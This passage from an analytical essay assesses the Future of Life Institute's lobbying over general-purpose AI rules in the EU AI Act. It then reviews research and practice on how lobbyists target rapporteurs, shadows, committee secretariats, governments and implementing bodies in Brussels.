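| Harm to "society as a whole" counts when classifying risk | Counts for the most capable GPAI models, but not in the test for high-risk systems | Partly met |
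| Outside inspection before release | Developers of models with systemic risk run their own evaluations | Not met |
| "Know your customer" checks | Developers must inform the companies that build on their models, but need not check on them | Not met |

FLI did fairly well on manipulation. The final Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. The ban applies if distorting someone's behaviour is either the objective or the effect, which addresses FLI's objection to Voss's requirement of intent. FLI also wanted the ban to cover harm to society at large, but it covers only harm to people and groups of people.

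The 2022 joint letter was less successful. Its ten signatories wanted GPAI developers to meet all the high-risk requirements. Most developers must instead write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers have only the last two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

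### How much credit FLI can take

The best argument for FLI's influence on the Act is its timing. It raised the problem in August 2021, before any institution had written about GPAI, and it had French contacts before France drafted the first duties. Uuk's author note in Tech Policy Press says he helped shape the Act's provisions on GPAI and systemic risk. Zenner's remarks and the ready-made amendments make that believable.

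It is much harder to show that the law would have looked different without Uuk. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) writes that other stakeholders gave the same warning in 2021. FLI acknowledges in its papers that its argument about the burden on small companies came from ALLAI, another organisation working on responsible AI. Uuk also describes the Slovenian text as an early hint that GPAI might need its own treatment, but does not mention that the text exempted GPAI. Without FLI's Brussels office, the governments would still have argued over that exemption. ChatGPT would also still have arrived while the Parliament was writing its position, so it is difficult to imagine an AI Act in 2024 that ignored GPAI.

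A demand that was mostly FLI's own would be a better test of its influence, because fewer others could have brought about the result. The customer checks come closest. FLI wrote the clause and its recital, and pointed out that Microsoft had proposed something similar for sensitive uses, but the final duties include no such checks. Outside inspection, which FLI had sought since at least March 2022, also failed. FLI mostly won where many others wanted the same thing or where one of the institutions already did.

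FLI is not alone in claiming some of the credit. ControlAI campaigned against the exemption in November and December 2023, and its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the exemption's defeat as an achievement of the group. ControlAI may have helped, but the Parliament's negotiators had a plenary mandate for binding rules and took part in the talks directly.

FLI's influence therefore seems to have been modest, but decent for a staff of two or three. It probably helped to get GPAI onto the agenda early, and gave negotiators arguments and wording they could use once they had decided to act.

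### Criticism of FLI's money and priorities

FLI's donors include Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Politico suggested in a profile of FLI that Musk's conduct at Twitter, which he had just bought, might make lawmakers wary of the group. It also raised FLI's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Some people in Brussels worried that FLI would draw attention away from more pressing problems and towards unlikely ones.

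Brakel replied that AI was already failing in dangerous ways. He cited plane crashes in which pilots could not override an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on algorithms that maximise engagement. He said more powerful systems might do more harm. In the January 2022 session, FLI's team had argued that bias in a foundation model can spread to everything built on it, so people worried about discrimination had reason to want the same rules as those worried about future AI.

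Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the complaint more harshly. He argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that are already happening, and cites the 2023 letter calling for a pause as an example. He does not name FLI, which organised the letter. He may be partly right about the industry's motives, but his argument does not fit FLI's lobbying on the AI Act well. FLI wanted outside inspectors to examine the largest AI companies' models, and it fought an opt-out that industry associations wanted to keep. The Parliament's 2023 text also added an assessment of effects on fundamental rights alongside the duties for foundation models, so the letter evidently had not stopped the Parliament from addressing present harms.

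The worry about priorities has since moved to enforcement. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that their focus on catastrophe increasingly influences which risks the Office puts first.

### Were the rules rushed?

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal, thinks the GPAI rules were a mistake made in haste. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post on the blog Silicon Continent, summarises an interview he gave to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. He recalled that ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council finalised its position and produced "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". With elections due in 2024, everyone wanted to pass something quickly. Lawmakers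 added a section on GPAI to a nearly finished bill and never reworked the risk categories, which the Commission had designed for a world without generative AI. The blog describes FLI's pause letter as part of this mood, though Mazzini does not mention the letter in the passages it quotes.

Uuk answered the general charge in July 2026 without naming Mazzini. He wrote that ChatGPT had made the gap in the proposal "politically impossible to ignore", but that FLI and others had spotted it in 2021 and the Council had worked on it throughout 2022. He also defended the decision to leave the details to a Code of Practice, which the EU can update without reopening the law.

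The dates support Uuk, since France's draft alone disproves the idea that nobody in Brussels had thought about GPAI before ChatGPT. This does not refute Mazzini's complaint, which is mainly about the quality of the drafting. The Parliament wrote its foundation-model rules in a few months of 2023, and the negotiators settled the systemic-risk tier in the last weeks of the trilogue. Nearly a thousand stakeholders then helped draft the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it explains took effect.

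## Whether the targeting works, and where it fails

FLI's campaign is a single case, and ChatGPT arrived in the middle of it. Political scientists who have studied many bills have good evidence that rapporteurs influence the Parliament's text more than other MEPs do. It is much less clear that lobbyists who reach a rapporteur get a more favourable law. Most research measures either what MEPs achieve or whom lobbyists contact, and hardly any connects the two.

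### How much a rapporteur can change

*War of Words* (Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2020) analyses 449,493 edits that MEPs proposed to 1,889 reports and opinions between 2009 and 2019. An edit is a run of words that an MEP wants to insert or delete, so one amendment can contain several. In the 2009–2014 Parliament, about 38 per cent of the edits reappeared in the text the committee adopted, compared with about 26 per cent in the next Parliament.

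Their model treats each edit as a contest against rival edits to the same words and against the Commission's original wording. In simplified form:

odds of success = *S* × *R* / *C*

In the model, an edit's odds of success depend on the strength of the MEPs who propose it and the combined strength of everything it competes with, and are multiplied by a bonus if the rapporteur proposes it. The fitted bonus was about 3.3 in the first Parliament and 3.7 in the second. At 3.7, an edit that would have a 25 per cent chance from an ordinary MEP has a 55 per cent chance if the same MEP is rapporteur.

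That probably overstates the rapporteur's power over things lobbyists care about. The model gives a corrected typo the same weight as a rewritten prohibition, and draft reports contain a lot of tidying-up that nobody opposes. It also counts an idea as rejected if a compromise amendment kept it in different words.

Edits to controversial laws are less likely to survive, whoever proposes them. MEPs proposed 3,154 edits to the GDPR, and 9 per cent survived, compared with 97 per cent of the 96 edits to a technical law on pressure equipment. For a law like the GDPR, the rapporteur's bonus would raise an edit's chance of survival from 9 per cent to about 24 per cent, so most of the rapporteur's edits would still fail.

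Lobbyists had little trouble getting MEPs to table their wording as amendments to the GDPR. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes LobbyPlag, a website that identified amendments MEPs had copied from lobbyists word for word. One MEP tabled more than 150 amendments to weaken the proposal, many of them copied, and later said he hadn't known that his assistant had submitted them. The campaign achieved far less than a lobbyist would have expected from the number of amendments tabled.

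Costello and Thomson (2010), in *The policy impact of leadership in committees*, found that the views of the median MEP, who has half the Parliament on either side, affected the Parliament's position more than anything about the rapporteur did. But rapporteurs did influence bills that the Parliament and Council settled early, as they now do with most laws, including the AI Act and the omnibus. National interests motivated rapporteurs more than their political group's interests did, so an advocate should find out what the rapporteur's home country wants from the bill.

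There is less evidence about shadow rapporteurs. Häge and Ringe write that shadows decisively influence the substance of laws and sway their colleagues' votes by how they present a bill. Kristof and colleagues' model has no separate bonus for shadows, so it can't measure that influence.

### What experienced lobbyists do

For *Organised Interest Representation and the European Parliament*, Marshall (2012) interviewed 94 lobbyists between 2007 and 2009. Two-thirds worked on financial services, and he chose people whom others in their field had identified as regular and prominent lobbyists. His results therefore may not apply to newcomers.

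All 81 lobbyists who answered the question wanted to start lobbying while the rapporteur was still writing the draft report. A hostile rapporteur seldom put them off. Of the 48 who could say how often they lobbied a rapporteur who opposed them, 25 always did and the other 23 did at least sometimes. After the draft came out, they had more MEPs to choose from and mostly went to allies. Of 77 lobbyists, 47 never asked an opponent to table an amendment.

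Marshall also followed 2,854 amendments to five financial bills through committee, using voting lists that officials gave him informally. The rapporteurs' drafts contained 699 of them, and MEPs tabled the other 2,155 later. About 1,330 of the later amendments succeeded, so a lobbyist who missed the draft still had a decent chance of getting an amendment through committee.

Ten MEPs accounted for 56 per cent of the successful later amendments. Just over half of the ten's amendments came from members who were not group coordinators, committee chairs or vice-chairs. Some of these members may have been shadow rapporteurs, a role Marshall did not count as an office. An advocate could look up who got amendments adopted on the last similar bill and add them to the list of rapporteurs and shadows.

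Lobbyists knew which MEPs were influential. When 52 lobbyists named the most influential MEPs on financial services, their choices closely matched the number of amendments each MEP had got through. Of the 44 who answered a question about whether they sometimes took a request to a less influential MEP instead, 38 said they did. Another 44 gave no answer, and several were annoyed by the question. Marshall infers that lobbyists took their weaker requests to less influential MEPs because those requests could have lost them the respect of an influential one.

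Marshall, in *Explaining Interest Group Interactions with Party Group Members in the European Parliament*, asked whether interest groups lobby powerful MEPs or friendly ones. In 724 survey responses from 2000, 2006 and 2010, MEPs reported how often nine kinds of group had contacted them. Power mattered, as members of the relevant committee had more contact with all nine kinds, and each report an MEP wrote increased contact with seven of them. Those increases ranged from 13 per cent for environmental groups to 101 per cent for women's organisations.

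Lobbyists favoured friendly political groups less than one might expect. EPP and centre-left MEPs reported broadly similar contact with both business and civil society, though Marshall's margins of error are wide enough to hide real differences. He thinks lobbyists approach both sides because they can't predict which groups will form the majority. Within the less friendly group, they looked for the members whose views were closest to their own. For each step to the right on a ten-point scale, an EPP member had 19 to 34 per cent less contact with civil society groups. A campaigner who gets nowhere with an EPP shadow could likewise approach the most sympathetic EPP member of the committee.

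Only 35 per cent of MEPs answered the surveys, and lobbyists may contact MEPs without influencing them. Marshall's work shows that experienced lobbyists act as though rapporteurs are worth the effort. They may well be right, but they could also be following a shared habit.

### The official who checks the facts

Marshall found that rapporteurs often check lobbyists' claims with the committee secretariat. Of 114 MEPs, 72 per cent named it as a main source for this. MEPs generally regarded secretariat officials as independent experts, but the officials were generalists who typically stayed in a post for less than two years. To check claims themselves, about 80 per cent of the officials used the Commission and nearly half used other lobbyists. A rapporteur who asks the secretariat for a neutral opinion may therefore get an argument that came from a lobbyist.

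Twelve of the 39 officials Marshall interviewed said they had written at least one entire draft report for a rapporteur.

Of 85 lobbyists who could answer, 66 had also put most of the points they raised with the rapporteur to the secretariat. Some of this took no separate effort, because secretariat officials often sit in on the rapporteur's meetings. Marshall did not measure how far the officials' advice changed the law. Still, sending them the same evidence it gives the rapporteur takes a small organisation almost no extra work.

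### Who met MEPs about AI

Corporate Europe Observatory twice counted the meetings on AI that MEPs had published. Schyns reported the first count, and the group's *Byte by byte* reported the second in November 2023.

| | 2019 to mid-January 2023 | January to mid-October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 |
| With companies and trade associations | 56% | 67% (185 meetings) |
| With civil society | 13% | about 10% |
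| Most frequent visitors | Google (28), the consumer group BEUC (18), Microsoft (14) | Google, Microsoft, the American Chamber of Commerce |

The 1,012 meetings involved 551 lobbyists, most of whom had only one or a few. The busiest month of 2023 was March, with 67 meetings, shortly after the co-rapporteurs proposed treating some AI-generated text as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

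The Parliament then dropped the idea and wrote lighter duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. It may have helped, but Voss had also objected that the proposal was too broad. Lobbyists also book meetings when they hear that a text is about to change, so one would expect many meetings in the month before a big change even if the lobbyists persuaded nobody.

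How the researchers coded the meetings also limits what the totals can show. They included any meeting whose title or related-subject field mentioned AI, in any language. The first count starts in 2019, well before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and includes meetings connected with a separate parliamentary committee on AI. A short chat counts the same as an hour-long discussion of a draft article with the rapporteur.

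Many lobby meetings are missing from the public record. Most MEPs did not yet have to publish theirs, and Pearson (2022) reported in *Transparency International EU finds patchy publication of lobby meetings among MEPs* that just over half had used the Parliament's publication system since 2019. Two of the AI Act's shadow rapporteurs, Lacapelle and Madison, published no meetings even after the researchers contacted them. The public record is still incomplete under stricter rules. The Good Lobby describes an investigation by the campaign group Reclaim Finance, which found that over 60 per cent of fossil-fuel lobbyists' visits to the Parliament in late 2025 matched no declared meeting.

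The "industry" category also includes organisations that wanted different things. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, advised its members not to sign the software associations' letter of September 2022 because larger companies would benefit at their expense. FLI is not among the ten most frequent visitors, although Voss's office knew its arguments well.

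MEPs from the EPP and Renew held 61 per cent of the industry meetings but only 23 per cent of those with civil society. The Greens and The Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings. Those two groups may just have been better at publishing their meetings, but if the share is accurate, campaigners held nearly half of their meetings with MEPs who already agreed with them.

Comparing texts has similar problems. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) used language models to match lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments. They tested the matches against retweets and declared meetings. Their best method scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that a match shows only similar views, which an MEP may have held before meeting any lobbyist. A better study would follow requests made in meetings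 through to the final law and compare them with similar requests from groups that got no meeting.

### Rivals in the same office

Any lobbyist can find out who the rapporteur is, so targeting gives nobody an advantage for long. The technology industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A parliamentary assistant told Schyns that Microsoft has an office a hundred metres from the Parliament and regularly meets people there, so it already knows them when a new bill arrives. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Parliament ban doesn’t impact Amazon’s meetings with lawmakers* that Amazon still had 66 meetings with MEPs in a year when its lobbyists were banned from the building.

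Small organisations can divide the work, with each taking a few articles and the others supporting its wording. They can also act as fact-checkers. In Marshall's research, 63 per cent of MEPs said they checked lobbyists' information with other interest groups. After a meeting with Google, an MEP's assistant may call a charity that knows the relevant clause thoroughly to check what the company said.

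### When the rapporteur loses the vote

A rapporteur who fails to build a majority loses control of the report, and Marshall notes that some end up voting against their own reports. Lobbyists use this risk as a threat. A Socialist MEP told him that some had warned the report would "be picked apart during committee" if it left out their position.

Advocates protect themselves by getting the same amendment tabled by several groups, including at least one that the majority needs. An election can change which groups the majority needs. In early 2023, Schyns found no published meetings on AI by any member of the far-right ID group. More recently, Meta has had 38 meetings with MEPs to the right of the EPP. Better disclosure explains some of the difference. The Good Lobby (2025) reports that declared meetings of all kinds rose by 314 per cent in the new Parliament's first year, under stricter disclosure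 rules. Meta also has good reason to talk to these MEPs, because the EPP can now win votes with their support.

Many civil rights groups will not want to lobby the far right, and some of their own members would object if they did. They can lobby the EPP's more sympathetic MEPs instead, which may be enough to stop the party from voting as a bloc with the groups to its right.

### Governments and closed talks

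The Parliament's text is only an opening offer to the Council. In the omnibus talks, the Parliament won only one of the twelve product exemptions it wanted. This is why companies lobby governments directly. During the 2023 trilogue, Meta sent governments a 134-page document with the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council in three columns. Meta put its own suggestions in a fourth column, which the negotiators' version reserved for the agreed text. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained this and other papers through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government.

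The papers also suggest how well connected some companies were. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments an updated position, arguing for rules on only the most capable foundation models. The press did not report that negotiators were considering separate tiers until four days later, so a campaigner who relied on the news would still have been arguing about the previous version.

More than a hundred civil society organisations publicly objected to a "filter" that let companies judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, and the Parliament's own legal service also criticised it. The negotiators still agreed to it in principle in late October.

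Large companies did not get everything they wanted either. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory feared that governments would get the rules for foundation models weakened or scrapped, but binding duties survived.

Advocates with members in several countries can ask each one to approach its national ministry before the Council settles its position. Once the trilogue starts, they need someone on a negotiator's staff who will tell them which article comes up next. They should also have wording ready that fits both the Parliament's text and the Council's. Freedom-of-information requests are worth making, but the answers often come too late to help with the same bill.

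### After the law passes

Rapporteurs have no formal control over how the Commission carries out a law. In March 2025, Benifei and six former shadow rapporteurs for the AI Act, including Voss, van Sparrentak and Hahn, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to object to a draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Council under Spain's presidency, also signed the letter.

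Under the Act, systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The draft Code made it voluntary for developers of the most powerful models to assess several of these risks. The signatories wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They argued that the drafters had confused whether the stricter rules apply to a model with which risks its developer must assess. A model's capabilities can determine whether the rules apply, but once they do, the developer must assess every kind of systemic risk, including those that do not depend on unusual capabilities.

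The signatories came from four political groups and had negotiated the law themselves, but they could only ask Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not change. One of FLI's partial successes, the wording on harm to society, was now at risk in the Code, which the Parliament would never vote on.

Former negotiators are still worth contacting at this stage because they can explain publicly what they meant. But the people to persuade are now the officials in the AI Office, the experts who draft codes and the committees that write technical standards. This work is slow and favours companies that can pay for it. A participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that it takes hours every week, which most NGOs cannot spare, while large companies have whole teams for it. An organisation that cares how a law works in practice should keep some of its budget for the years after the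 vote.
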